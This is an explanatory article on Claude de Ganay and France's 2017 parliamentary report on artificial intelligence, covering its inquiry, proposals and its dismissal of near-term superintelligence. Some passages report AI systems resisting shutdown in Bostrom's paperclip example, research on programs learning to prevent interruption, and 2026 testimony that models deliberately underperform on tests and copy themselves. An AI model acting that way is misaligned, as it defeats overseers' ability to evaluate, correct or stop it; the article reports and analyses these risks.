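# Claude de Ganay and France's 2017 parliamentary report on artificial intelligence

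## Claude de Ganay and the making of the 2017 report

Claude de Ganay (born in Paris on 5 September 1953) is a French politician of the centre-right party Les Républicains. From June 2012 to June 2022 he sat in the National Assembly, the lower house of the French Parliament, for the third constituency of the Loiret, a largely rural area upstream of Orléans. He also served on the Assembly's defence committee. His views on artificial intelligence (AI) are on record because he was twice a rapporteur on the subject, meaning a member who leads a parliamentary inquiry and writes its report. He and the senator Dominique Gillot wrote the French Parliament's first full report on AI, which came to a vote on 14 March 2017. Three months later he kept his seat by 59 votes. In 2020 he co-wrote a report on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

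Gillot was a Socialist senator for the Val-d'Oise, north of Paris, and chaired the national council that helps ministers shape policy on scientific and technical culture. A 2015 conference of French university presidents had already drawn her attention to AI.

### The Office and its procedure

The two wrote for the Parliamentary Office for the Evaluation of Scientific and Technological Choices (OPECST in French, "the Office" below), a joint body of deputies and senators that advises but does not legislate. A law of 8 July 1983 created it to inform Parliament of the consequences of scientific and technological choices (OPECST, 2023). It had 35 members in March 2017.

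The Office cannot choose its own subjects; another parliamentary body, usually a committee, has to refer a question to it. For a later AI report, the governing bureaux of both houses made the referral jointly, which the minutes of OPECST's *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »* (2024) describe as rare. The Office then names rapporteurs, who begin with a feasibility study of what people already know about the subject, which lines of inquiry look promising, and whether useful results can come in time. On that basis they recommend dropping the matter, rewording the question or going ahead. If the study goes ahead, the rapporteurs hold hearings, travel, write the report, and put it to the members' vote.

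### About six months of work

The Senate's economic affairs committee made the referral on 29 February 2016. The Office named de Ganay and Gillot on 18 May, and they presented their feasibility study on 28 June. In *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (2017), they explain that they had only a little over six months, because hearings and visits began in September and Parliament suspended its work at the end of February 2017 for the presidential and legislative elections. They call this very short for such a subject and describe the result as exploratory work for others to continue.

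The feasibility study had at least shown a gap to fill. The Office had published on robots and the law, digital health, computer security and big data in farming, but never on AI as a whole. The rapporteurs also found no public report from elsewhere that took stock of the technology, its opportunities and its risks. The closest were a May 2016 draft report on civil-law rules for robotics by Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament, and a 2012 proposal for a green paper on the legal aspects of robotics.

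They listed nine possible fields of inquiry and kept five: public research, private research, philosophy and ethics, politics and law, and education. Finance and industry had lower priority because they were further from the Office's expertise. Medicine appears only in examples, since they thought it deserved its own report. They covered transhumanism, the movement that hopes to enhance human beings through technology, in part, as an ethical question. They excluded defence because its regulation is largely an international matter and because military secrecy would have made information extremely hard to get.

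De Ganay and Gillot approached all five fields through ethics. They write that this focus helped them resist the temptation to draw up a binding legal framework, which would have frozen the rules and slowed innovation. By the end of the inquiry, they were still not convinced that legislation was urgent. That is a defensible view of a fast-moving technology, but they had built a preference against early law into their method before the hearings began.

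### Whom they met

In France the rapporteurs heard mostly researchers, including the mathematician Stéphane Mallat, the roboticist Raja Chatila, and the computer scientists Jean-Gabriel Ganascia and Laurence Devillers. They also heard Max Dauchet, chairman of CERNA, the ethics commission of the public research bodies in digital science; Cédric Sauviat, president of a French association against AI that wants a worldwide ban on AI research; and Verity Harding of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. A full day of public hearings followed at the Senate on 19 January 2017, with the minister for digital affairs, the head of the data-protection authority and representatives of Google and Facebook. The hearings drew 97,182 live viewers on Facebook, a record audience for the Senate.

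Their first trip abroad was to Geneva, on 21 and 22 September 2016, where they met scientists from two large brain-simulation projects. In mid-December they went to Britain and met staff of the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, as well as Stephen Metcalfe, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. They were in the United States from 22 to 29 January 2017. In Washington they met with Senator Ted Cruz, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation. They then visited MIT and Harvard, followed by Stanford, Berkeley, Google, Facebook, Apple and Salesforce in California. They also visited OpenAI, which was then little more than a year old.

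Their visit to Brussels on 8 and 9 February disappointed de Ganay and Gillot. Gillot told the Office that they were better informed than the European Commission's teams, and de Ganay added that the people they met there had not known that the White House and the House of Commons had published reports on AI.

The list includes researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the directors of two sister centres in Cambridge, a project director at the Future of Life Institute near Boston, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook. These were the people and places most closely associated with concern about the long-term dangers of AI. The rapporteurs had met people on this side of the debate before they wrote their dismissal of a near-term superintelligence.

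### AI as they found it

The inquiry became timely on 15 March 2016, two weeks after the referral, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo completed a 4 to 1 win over the Go champion Lee Sedol. Many had thought such a win impossible because they believed Go required a subtlety unique to human intelligence. In January 2017, Carnegie Mellon University's program Libratus beat four professional poker players over 20 days and 120,000 hands. Poker posed a different problem from Go or chess because players cannot see their opponents' cards and must allow for bluffing.

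AlphaGo relied in part on deep learning, the technique behind most of the progress that the rapporteurs describe. Its basic unit is the artificial neuron, a small calculation that loosely resembles a brain cell. The neuron multiplies each of several input numbers by a coefficient called a weight and adds the results. If the sum passes a threshold, the neuron gives a positive output; otherwise it gives zero. Engineers often replace the threshold with a smooth curve, the sigmoid y = 1/(1 + e^−x), so that the output rises gradually from 0 to 1. They arrange the neurons in layers, each feeding the next, and a "deep" network has dozens to hundreds of layers.

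Training sets the network's weights, usually from labelled examples such as pictures marked "cat" or "dog". The program compares the network's answer with the right one, passes the error back through the layers and corrects each weight a little, then repeats this over many examples. A well-trained network can also classify pictures that were not among the examples, but one that is trained too long or is the wrong size fits its examples too closely and does badly on new ones.

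Artificial neurons date from the 1940s, and the method of passing errors backwards from the 1980s. In de Ganay and Gillot's account, the change in the 2010s was a greater supply of data and computing power. ImageNet, a public collection for training image-recognition programs, held ten million labelled images by 2016. The cost of storing a gigabyte had fallen from about 10 million dollars in the 1950s to 4 cents in 2015, and graphics processors, which owed much of their development to video-game players, suited the calculations very well. Gillot told the Office that no satisfactory explanation existed for why these networks work so well, and the rapporteurs call the resulting opacity a "black box".

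All these systems were what the rapporteurs call weak AI, meaning that each was limited to particular tasks. Strong AI would be a machine with intelligence comparable to a human's, and they use "singularity" for the hypothetical passage from weak to strong AI. Gillot illustrated the gap between the two with AlphaGo, which was perhaps the best Go player of all time but could not speak or tell a cat from a dog, as any human beginner at Go can. AI systems were generally poor at conversation, and Devillers described the chatbots of the day as having no memory and following scripts of questions and answers.

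The rapporteurs set this progress against sixty years of overoptimistic forecasts. AI got its name at a summer school at Dartmouth College in 1956. Two years later Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had both taken part, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years; IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Funders lost patience, and a first "AI winter" began. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist using rules of the form "if this condition holds, take that action". They worked in narrow fields, such as diagnosing blood infections, but became unmanageable in wider ones, so a second winter followed in the 1990s.

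De Ganay and Gillot called their own time a springtime of AI and took the earlier cycles as a reason not to expect too much of the near future. The history is sound but only partly supports their advice, because they also note in their introduction that some people had expected too little and ruled out a computer victory at Go.

### Three words and fifteen proposals

The report's title is a call for AI that is *maîtrisée*, *utile* and *démystifiée*. The Office's English summary, *Toward a Controlled, Useful and Demystified Artificial Intelligence* (2017), uses "controlled" for the first word, although *maîtrisée* also suggests mastery of a skill or a subject. Each of the three adjectives heads a group of proposals.

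| Word | What the rapporteurs mean by it | Proposals | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Systems as safe, transparent and fair as possible | 1–5 | Restraint in regulating research, a charter, ethics teaching, a national ethics institute, retraining of workers |
| Useful | Benefits for everyone, in keeping with humanist values and after a broad public debate | 6–11 | Research, industry, higher education, the place of women |
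| Demystified | An end to catastrophist visions without foundation, which they hold largely responsible for public distrust | 12–15 | Schools, public information, alarmist portrayals of AI |

The grouping is a little loose. Retraining workers has no obvious connection with control, and Bruno Sido, the Office's first vice-president, objected that the fifth proposal did not belong in the text because the Office does not deal with social or tax questions. "Demystified" also differs from the other two words because it sets no requirement for the technology. It reflects a belief that people distrust AI mainly because others have misinformed them.

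### Who said what on 14 March

Cédric Villani, the mathematician and deputy who wrote the government's 2018 AI strategy report, later praised the quality of the 2017 report and credited it to "our colleague Claude de Ganay", according to the minutes of OPECST's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle*. De Ganay shares that credit with Gillot, and the minutes of the adoption meeting, printed at the end of their report, make it possible to distinguish between the two.

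Gillot spoke first, covering the origin and scope of the inquiry, the history of AI, and deep learning. De Ganay then discussed the state of research in France and abroad, the power of the large technology companies, employment, education, and the ethical and legal questions. He told his colleagues about a constituent, the grand master of a village brotherhood in Cernoy-en-Berry, who had explained to him what robots might do for old and isolated people in the countryside. Gillot returned to discuss safety, bias, black boxes and the singularity, and presented proposals 1 to 5. De Ganay presented proposals 6 to 15 and the closing passage, in which he called the idea that superintelligence was imminent "pure fantasy".

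De Ganay said the best-known sentence that day, but Gillot had argued the case for it and had used the same expression. Both signed the joint text, which in a few places attributes an opinion to de Ganay alone. For instance, he deplores that Apple's product launches never include any teaching about AI, and he asks journalism schools to encourage a balanced treatment of the subject. The two disagreed openly on one point, whether to consider social contributions on robots that replace workers. Gillot wanted the idea discussed and de Ganay opposed it.

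In the discussion, several members found the proposals too French. De Ganay answered that the first, second and seventh were meant to be European. Jean-Yves Le Déaut, the Office's president, wanted every robot and AI system to remain under human control, and asked the rapporteurs to repeat the point in their conclusion. Gillot agreed, and the members adopted the text unanimously, subject to drafting corrections. The printed conclusion omits the sentence Le Déaut asked for. It mentions the government's AI plan of late March, and an earlier chapter cites a DeepMind paper from April 2017, so the rapporteurs were still adding to the text after the vote.

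## Is superintelligence a real danger? The report's answer and the case against it

De Ganay and Gillot wrote that it makes no sense to deny that strong AI could exist, and that it is just as unreasonable to say whether it is imminent or when it will arrive, because nobody can demonstrate such things scientifically. They thought it uncertain whether superintelligence was a real threat over the long term. They called the idea that it would arrive in the short or medium term "pure fantasy", in the words de Ganay used on 14 March.

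They are less careful elsewhere. In the chapter on the singularity, they also call the idea that algorithms could become conscious a "fantasy", and then use the same word for strong AI itself, though they had just declined to deny that it was possible. Their conclusion is the firmest sentence in the report, but also one of the hardest to test, because it doesn't define "short" or "medium" in years. Earlier in the chapter, they make the much weaker claim that nothing guarantees a superintelligence within the coming decades, and their heading for that passage allows that the singularity may be a risk in the long run.

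### Why they thought the alarm misplaced

Their best evidence was the narrowness of the systems they had seen, such as AlphaGo, which could only play Go. Laurence Devillers called the comparison between AlphaGo and its human opponent invalid because a hundred engineers were at work behind the machine. The American entrepreneur and writer Jerry Kaplan similarly said that a supermarket calculator outperforms people of the past who were brilliant at arithmetic, yet nobody calls it intelligent. In his view, engineers were automating one well-defined problem after another, not building a superintelligence.

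De Ganay and Gillot also relied on the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a catalogue of rules to answer questions written in Chinese. The replies are sensible, so a Chinese speaker outside concludes that someone in the room speaks the language. Searle inferred that a computer following rules can only simulate understanding. The Turing test, which checks whether a machine's conversation can pass for a person's, would not detect the difference. But Searle accepts that the replies are good and disputes only the understanding behind them, so the thought experiment sets no limit on what a machine could do to people.

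A related argument was that human intelligence cannot be reduced to calculation, and that the prophets of catastrophe forget emotions and the intelligence of the body. This draws on an old dispute over computationalism, the theory that thinking consists of applying rules to information. Much of the criticism the rapporteurs cite was aimed at rule-following, but deep learning belongs to a rival tradition, connectionism, which tries to explain thought without a system of rules. They also quote the sociologist Dominique Cardon, who finds the idea of strong AI anthropomorphic because people project human ways of reasoning onto machines. His warning is fair, but it also applies to anyone who thinks a machine needs feelings and a body to outperform people.

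Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, saw no reason in July 2016 to expect a moment when machines overtake people, and he attributed many of the disaster scenarios to authors who did not know the limits of the field. Raja Chatila held that machines lacked a sense of their own actions. Both experts knew what existing systems could not do, but forecasting is a different skill. LeCun had been more tentative in his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France in February 2016. He argued there that truly intelligent machines would have to wait for a solution to unsupervised learning, in which a program learns without labelled examples. He said this might take years or decades, and "in truth, we don't know".

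The idea that people and machines complement each other finally persuaded the rapporteurs. The biologist François Taddéi told them that in chess a human and a machine together could beat either one alone, and they concluded that the world was heading for "augmented intelligence" rather than a rival to humanity. They cite no match results. Chess is also an unreliable guide, since a human partner helps only while he or she can see something the program misses.

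### The case for taking it seriously

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the classic argument in 1965. A machine that far surpassed every human being in all intellectual activities could design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. Those machines could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would quickly leave people behind. The first machine to surpass people in this way would therefore be the last invention they ever needed to make. The rapporteurs quote the passage in a footnote but stop mid-sentence, before Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

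Good gives no date, so his argument is compatible with the rapporteurs' agnosticism about timing. The argument depends on each improvement making the next one easier. If better designs become steadily harder to find, or need years of experiments and new factories, progress could remain gradual.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, addressed control in *Superintelligence* (2014). He treats intelligence as skill in finding ways to achieve a goal. That skill can serve almost any goal, so a more intelligent machine will not necessarily be kinder. Almost any goal also gives a machine reasons to keep running, to prevent changes to that goal and to acquire resources. In his best-known example, a machine built to make paperclips resists being switched off and, without malice, turns everything within reach into paperclips. Critics usually reply that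 engineers need not build machines that pursue one goal so relentlessly, and would notice and correct bad behaviour long before it became catastrophic. The dispute is therefore about engineering and competition between developers, and the Chinese room argument has little bearing on it.

De Ganay and Gillot met Bostrom and cite the book, but they do not answer this argument. Their main opponent is Ray Kurzweil, the American futurist employed by Google, who predicted that machines would rival human intelligence by 2020 and surpass it in 2045. De Ganay and Gillot call him the chief propagator of this "existential risk", a risk to the survival of humanity. A few pages later they call him the chief prophet of transhumanism, which they describe as a utopia. The second description suits him much better, because he looks forward to the singularity and expects humans to become immortal in 2042.

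The rapporteurs reject the transhumanist project of abolishing death and suffering as a denial of human nature. They write that the movement resembles a religion and that AI must not become an act of faith. Gillot told the Office that she did not believe in transhumanism at all. The rapporteurs had some reason to discuss it alongside superintelligence, since Bostrom had also founded an institute close to the movement, as de Ganay pointed out. But their objections to transhumanism do not answer Good's reasoning, which does not depend on anyone wanting to live for ever.

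Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, warned the rapporteurs that strong AI might come sooner than expected. They mention his warning in half a sentence and leave out his reasons. They then describe a Google study of October 2016 in which two programs, given the goal of keeping their messages confidential, developed forms of encryption they had not been taught, but they draw no conclusion from it.

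### The open letter and the smokescreen

The rapporteurs trace the public alarm to an open letter of January 2015. They find it striking that "no serious argument" supported the letter's warning of a malevolent drift in AI, and they blame the letter for feeding irrational fears.

The letter itself, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is much milder than this suggests. Its signatories start from the view that AI is progressing steadily and will probably affect society more and more. They expect huge benefits, so they think researchers should study how to obtain them while avoiding "potential pitfalls". In the version that Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015) printed in *AI Magazine* under the same title, they conclude that this work is important and timely and can start at once, in fields from economics and law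 to computer security. A longer 2015 document with the same title accompanied the letter and gave many examples.

The rapporteurs were right that the letter does not prove that AI will turn on people, but its signatories were asking for research, not trying to prove that. De Ganay and Gillot may have been answering the press coverage more than the text. Bostrom, who had signed the letter, had already developed an argument about loss of control in his book. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by one of the Cambridge centres that the rapporteurs contacted, also lists Stuart Russell, all three founders of DeepMind and a research director at Microsoft among the early signatories. LeCun's complaint about people who do not know the field hardly fits them. The 2017 report cites one of the DeepMind founders, Mustafa Suleyman, as a voice of caution for saying that nobody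 can foresee the date of strong AI.

On 14 March de Ganay said that the large technology companies and Elon Musk, through their many ethics initiatives, gave too much attention to the risk that a strong AI might wipe out humanity. He wondered whether they wanted to clear themselves of blame or to distract from present problems such as data use and privacy. He added that the rapporteurs had not decided and gave the companies the benefit of the doubt. The rapporteurs were less generous in their pages on transhumanism, where they write of "chimeras or smokescreens" that keep people from asking the relevant questions.

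The evidence from 2015 does not support the suspicion. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) reports that Musk gave the Future of Life Institute 10 million dollars for research on keeping AI beneficial. The gift may have helped his reputation, but it also paid for work on the problem. The letter's signatories also named law, economics and computer security among the subjects to study, so they were hardly steering attention away from the present. If motives matter, so do those of the experts whom the rapporteurs quote in favour of reassurance. Among them, LeCun worked for Facebook, Greg Corrado for Google and Rob High for IBM, and all three companies had products to sell to a nervous public.

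### Harm without a will

Much of the rapporteurs' case assumes that a dangerous machine would need a humanlike mind, but their own chapter on safety contains a counterexample. Since 2016, Thierry Berthier, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia and Olivier Kempf had been studying how AI systems might drift into a military crisis. They assumed that the systems had no will to harm and no understanding of their surroundings or their own activity, and they considered only capabilities that existed or were under development, notably in DARPA's programmes. In their scenario, the danger comes from the way human choices and automatic mechanisms combine, so the whole chain can be dangerous even if each element is harmless alone.

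The rapporteurs also cite Ganascia among the researchers who doubted that superintelligence would arrive soon. His two views are consistent, because the scenario requires neither strong AI nor consciousness. The scenario shows that a machine can do harm without malice, but it does not establish a risk of extinction.

In the same chapter, the rapporteurs mention Google's 2016 work on programs that might learn to prevent people from interrupting them, which is close to what one would expect from Bostrom's argument. They then adapt a phrase of the philosopher Raymond Aron to say that since peace with the machines is improbable, the task is to make war impossible. This is odd in a report whose conclusion relegates confrontation between people and machines to dystopian science fiction. The Future of Life Institute's signatories had made their case without such imagery. By intelligence they meant,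 roughly, the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences, which a system can have whether or not it is conscious.

By 2026 researchers were studying loss of control through experiments. OPECST's *Audition publique sur « Où va l'IA »* (2026) records the evidence the Office heard on the subject on 2 April. Arthur Grimonpont of the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety research and campaign group, drew on the international report on AI safety. He told members that advanced models can detect when they are being tested and deliberately score low if a high score might count against their release. He added that models can copy themselves across the internet or improve themselves, and that researchers had begun to observe such behaviour, at least under experimental conditions. Experiments of this kind show a system working against the people checking it, though they do not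 show that a model could escape for good. Researchers can observe such behaviour without settling whether the system is conscious.

### From AlphaGo to general models

The argument that AI systems are narrow has held up least well. At the OPECST hearing, Jean Ponce, a computer scientist at the École normale supérieure, said that one of the largest models can answer questions or carry out tasks that have nothing to do with one another, much as a person does. He called this generality one of the revolutions of contemporary AI. Patrick Pérez, who heads the Paris laboratory Kyutai, said that in some fields language models had gone from primary-school to university level within a year. Many of them now also work with images and sound.

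Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, deputy director for science at the computing institute Inria, described even greater progress in mathematics, from student level to researcher level in about a year. Some of his colleagues reported that proofs which would have taken them weeks now took hours. Grimonpont added that the tasks a model could complete fairly reliably had grown in two years from a few minutes long to several hours. These accounts date from April, and the models have improved since.

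The obstacle LeCun named in 2016 also looks different now. Language models learn largely without labelled examples, by using the internal coherence of their data. LeCun does not think this has produced the machines he had in mind. He has left Meta, Facebook's parent company, and founded a company to build "world models", systems that learn how their surroundings behave and can predict the results of an action.

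Other sceptics at the hearing had not changed their minds either. Chatila, by then a member of the Office's scientific council, said that so-called reasoning models create only an illusion of reasoning. Laurent Simon, a computer scientist in Bordeaux, compared their intermediate steps to a novel in which a character spells out his thoughts. He said that a model can reach a correct conclusion through false steps, but agreed that the method gives better results. As in the Chinese room argument, the sceptics accepted the performance but disputed the process behind it. Their objection matters in practice when someone must rely on an answer that nobody can check. The rapporteurs' remark about the intelligence of the body has held up better than their argument that AI is narrow, since Chatila thought that robots able to understand the physical world were probably still at an early stage.

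The evidence on how well humans and machines work together is mixed. Gerbeau described leading mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao, who combine AI with proof-checking software. This is the kind of collaboration the rapporteurs had hoped for. Gerbeau also said that some senior programmers now write almost no code and no longer have time to reread what the AI writes. These programmers are contributing less and less to the work and also supervising it less.

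The rapporteurs' dismissal of a near-term superintelligence has not been refuted, since no machine yet surpasses people across all intellectual abilities. But its best support in 2017 was that general ability seemed far off, judging by the systems of the day, and today's systems no longer justify that inference.

### An unknown date and an unlikely event

In their thirteenth proposal, the rapporteurs call for campaigns to inform the public about AI, including the message that the advent of strong AI "remains unlikely". This is hard to reconcile with their view that nobody can say anything scientific about when it will come.

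The two statements are partly compatible. A person may think an earthquake unlikely this year without knowing when the next one will strike. But calling an event unlikely is still a forecast. It needs evidence, such as a record of past earthquakes, which the rapporteurs had ruled out in this case. The message also has no time limit, so it goes further than their own conclusion, which leaves the long term open. If the date is unknown, an early arrival is also possible, and Armstrong's warning deserved as much space as LeCun's reassurance. An accurate campaign would have told people that most of the specialists consulted thought strong AI was distant, but some disagreed and none could prove their view.

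### The Office since 2023

De Ganay and Gillot had treated the danger largely as a misunderstanding to clear up, but the Office returned to it in a public debate on 6 July 2023, a little over half a year after the release of ChatGPT. According to Henriet and Piednoir (2023), in *L’OPECST, 40 ans de science au Parlement*, "Is artificial intelligence a threat?" was one of four controversies the Office debated at the Senate for its fortieth anniversary, after an online consultation on the choice of themes. The other three concerned renewable energy, pesticides and carbon capture.

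The rapporteurs for the Office's November 2024 report heard two leading researchers disagree. LeCun expected much smaller advances in the years ahead and compared the field to people digging who would eventually hit granite. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, thought that artificial general intelligence, roughly what the 2017 report calls strong AI, could arrive very soon. When the Office discussed the report, someone mentioned a video on the "existential horror" of a paperclip factory, based on the example that Bostrom made famous. Stéphane Piednoir, the Office's president, recalled at the 2026 hearing that the video had made a strong impression on members. Chatila said it showed what a stupid AI can produce, and Piednoir agreed that it was a caricature. Bostrom would dispute the word "stupid", because the machine in his example is extremely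 capable of pursuing its goal, and only the goal is foolish.

Corinne Narassiguin, one of the 2024 rapporteurs, summed up the position during the same OPECST hearing by saying that existential risks remained very present but had been somewhat set aside in favour of shorter-term risks in everyday use. She then turned to digital sovereignty, and the discussion continued on that subject. Grimonpont had just asked for a binding international agreement, modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, to prohibit uses and capabilities of AI that pose unacceptable risks across borders. Piednoir favoured safeguards where possible, especially for personal data and copyright, but thought going further was unrealistic because nobody could stop AI.

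Daniel Andler, a philosopher on the Office's scientific council, closed the hearing by warning that all the participants took an interest in AI and supported its development, which encouraged them to believe that progress was inevitable. He said many people now thought that artificial general intelligence was coming and that everyone would have to get used to it.

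## Research, education and work: the proposals, their influence and other parliaments' answers

On 14 March 2017 de Ganay also raised the problem that foreign companies were hiring people France had trained to build AI.

He said private companies led the field, even in basic research. American firms had recruited many of the best-known academics, including LeCun and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had gone to Google. China was rising fast. According to de Ganay and Gillot, it had led the world in publications on deep learning for three years, and its five-year plan included AI-related projects worth 100 billion yuan over three years. De Ganay feared that the race between the large platforms might end in monopoly.

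France had good researchers and 240 start-ups specialising in AI, and Facebook had chosen Paris over London for a laboratory in 2015. But foreign groups bought the start-ups as soon as they looked viable. Stéphane Mallat told the rapporteurs that for several years every graduate of the specialised master's courses at the École normale supérieure had left the country immediately. The rapporteurs give no figures for this, and Facebook's laboratory suggests that at least some graduates could work for an American company without leaving Paris. The researchers who stayed were poorly organised. The French association for AI had about 300 members, while an informal machine-learning group in Paris had 5,205.

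### Slower money for research

De Ganay and Gillot wanted to make basic research, especially public research, central again. They tied this to their call for a "controlled" AI, because they thought only basic research could explain how deep learning reaches its results or deal with bias in the data. That is probably their best argument for public money, since a company whose product already sells has little reason to pay for a theory of why it works.

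State grants of three to five years also seemed too short to de Ganay and Gillot. They preferred the approach of the American National Science Foundation, or of a ten-year project in Tokyo to build a program that could pass the entrance examination of the city's most prestigious university. The program had failed four years running, and its designers used each failure to improve it. De Ganay and Gillot also opposed separate funding streams for fields such as vision, robotics and decision-making, and worried that the government's investment bodies were moving towards them. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia told them that European programmes accepted fewer than 8% of applications, in some cases 2%, and were so bureaucratic that teams hired specialist firms to put their projects together. He thought this led to expensive and conventional research, and preferred light agreements between one company team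 and one public laboratory.

The rapporteurs declined to estimate what their plan would cost. They quote Bertrand Braunschweig, who directed Inria's Saclay centre and thought France needed about €100 million a year for ten years in combined public and private money. Because they gave no total of their own, a minister could easily agree with them and spend very little.

Several other proposals concerned data, laboratories and funding for researchers. Since most machine learning relied on labelled examples, the state could assemble large labelled collections of French text, job-market data and anonymised health records, with partners such as the national library and the public employment service. National prize competitions modelled on DARPA's could then use these collections. France would also get at least one international centre of excellence, perhaps two or three, though these could be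 networks of existing laboratories. Funding should favour socially useful work in health, disability or disaster management. They write that applied research should not focus only on high-frequency trading, an example they admit is a caricature.

### An Airbus for AI

The seventh proposal calls for European champions on the model of Airbus. The rapporteurs already had a cautionary example in Quaero, a project that France conceived in 2004 and launched in 2008 with German support. It was supposed to lay the foundations for European search engines that could search images, sound and video as well as text. Its backers abandoned it in 2013, and Google kept its near-monopoly.

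De Ganay and Gillot do not explain what Airbus did right and Quaero did wrong. They mention that European competition law makes large mergers difficult, and ask for easier access to supercomputers and continued help for small firms. But Airbus combined existing aircraft makers, and Europe had few comparable AI companies to combine. In *Les hauts et les bas du plan France Intelligence Artificielle* (Opinions Libres, 2017), a critique of the government's spring 2017 plan, the consultant Olivier Ezratty likewise notes that France had few industrial companies specialising in AI.

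The rapporteurs also wanted to consider "protections" for French laboratories, but did not say what form these might take. They said North American and Chinese multinationals were plundering the laboratories' researchers. A year later, in OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 14* (2018), Cédric Villani argued that a protectionist policy would waste the momentum that was drawing foreign laboratories to France, and that the country should compete by improving its own research. He shared the rapporteurs' fear of losing researchers, though, and warned that the foreign laboratories would absorb them if French public research did not improve.

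### Women, schools and the general public

Women held 28% of jobs in the French digital sector, compared with 48% in the rest of the economy, and many of them worked as secretaries. The rapporteurs wanted more women and minorities in AI research, partly because they thought a more diverse workforce would be more alert to bias in algorithms and data.

Bruno Sido was not convinced, saying he knew of no sexism or refusal of diversity in science and that the Americans boasted of taking the best people from the whole world. Fabienne Keller, another senator, replied that her old physics teacher used to describe the number of women in science as a product of successive factors, all smaller than one. Girls were already a minority in the scientific baccalaureate, and women made up only 24% of researchers in robotics. Keller's account explains how the shortage can arise even if laboratories choose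 fairly, so Sido's objection doesn't refute it. She suggested positive discrimination. De Ganay agreed that more women should join but said he did not know how to achieve this, and the eleventh proposal contains no measure that would do so.

The rapporteurs were more definite about schools. Computing classes were mostly optional and often left out AI. They wanted this fixed urgently, along with stronger mathematics and better training for teachers. For adults, they proposed educational television, campaigns on the practical effects of automation, and an international trade fair modelled on the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas. De Ganay added that adapting people's skills was not enough, and that the country should debate what kind of society it wanted.

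De Ganay suggested that private companies share the cost of these campaigns through bodies such as the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon had founded in 2016. This is a strange choice, because he had just asked whether the same companies were using their ethics initiatives as a smokescreen, and they would be helping to fund public information about their own products.

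### Should machines pay social contributions?

Forecasts of the share of jobs that automation would destroy ranged from 9% to 47%. A French advisory council on employment put the share under threat below 10%, but expected half of all existing jobs to change substantially. The rapporteurs believed such studies underestimated the number of new jobs, and admitted that nobody knew the net effect. They proposed that employers retrain staff through courses in working hours, perhaps every five years, and suggested that some of those workers might go on to train, check or repair AI systems.

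Gillot went further in her own name, suggesting that employers might pay social contributions on autonomous machines that replaced human workers. These would supplement the existing contributions that finance French social protection. The idea came from Mady Delvaux's report to the European Parliament. If a company replaces a cashier with a machine, the pension and health funds lose the contributions on the cashier's wages, and Gillot wanted people to consider how to make up the loss.

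De Ganay replied that such a levy would send a bad signal and discourage research, innovation and business. He said that companies using robots already paid value-added tax and corporation tax, and that the state should make sure any that did not pay did so. He called this the rapporteurs' only disagreement, then added that even "disagreement" was too strong a word.

Jean-Yves Le Déaut asked where a robot ends and an ordinary machine begins. A spreadsheet can replace a clerk, but few people would call it a robot. Gillot's position was also less firm than it first appeared. When a colleague mentioned Benoît Hamon, the Socialist candidate for president, she agreed that he proposed a robot tax but thought it a poor solution because it would send a negative signal to AI research. De Ganay objected to her proposed contributions in nearly the same words, and the two charges would affect a company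 in much the same way.

De Ganay had the better case against the levy, but his alternative answers Gillot's worry only if the profits from automation remain taxable in France and Parliament directs enough of the revenue to social protection. Catherine Procaccia wanted to consider the question as part of a general review of how France finances social protection, and Sido wanted to leave it to Parliament's permanent committees. The text the members adopted contains no levy.

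### Alarmist robots and free speech

In the fifteenth proposal, de Ganay and Gillot call for vigilance about "spectacular and alarmist" uses of the idea of AI and about the way people portray robots. They add that this must respect freedom of creation and expression. They suggest two mild concrete measures. The advertising industry's own regulator could check advertisements, and companies could sign a non-binding charter against using "AI" as a marketing label. The charter would have been useful, since a company that exaggerates what its software can do misleads its customers.

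The problem is a sentence suggesting that they might draw on existing "legislative" regimes as well as professional codes. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects opinions that alarm people, and a state may restrict them only by law and where necessary in a democratic society. Restricting a false claim about a product can meet that test, but restricting a novel about a robot uprising or an article warning of superintelligence cannot, particularly when the rapporteurs held that nobody could prove such a forecast right or wrong.

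The rapporteurs' own recommendations show how hard it is to draw the line. They praise *La Faute à l'algo*, an educational series of short episodes on real software failures, with subjects from virtual currencies to the transparency of algorithms. Its fictional frame is set in 2098, when algorithms have taken control of society, so a strict reading of the fifteenth proposal would put the series under suspicion.

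### From one government to the next

The report appeared at the end of François Hollande's presidency. His government had launched its France IA initiative in January 2017 and published the details in late March. De Ganay regretted that the plan came too late for the national research strategies. Emmanuel Macron won the presidential election in May, and in September his prime minister, Édouard Philippe, asked Villani for a new strategy. Gillot left the Senate that autumn.

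The Office provided some continuity, because Villani had become its first vice-president. He named the 2017 report and the France IA report among the excellent sources his team could start from. When he presented his interim findings in December (OPECST, *Compte rendu n° 8*, 2017), he described part of his work on French industry as an extension of Gillot and de Ganay's. He also corrected their picture of China, whose "potential" giants had by then emerged, with enormous market values and stocks of data. In April 2018 he said the pair had already insisted that AI needs explaining to the public. He agreed with them that the singularity would not be the danger for a long time.

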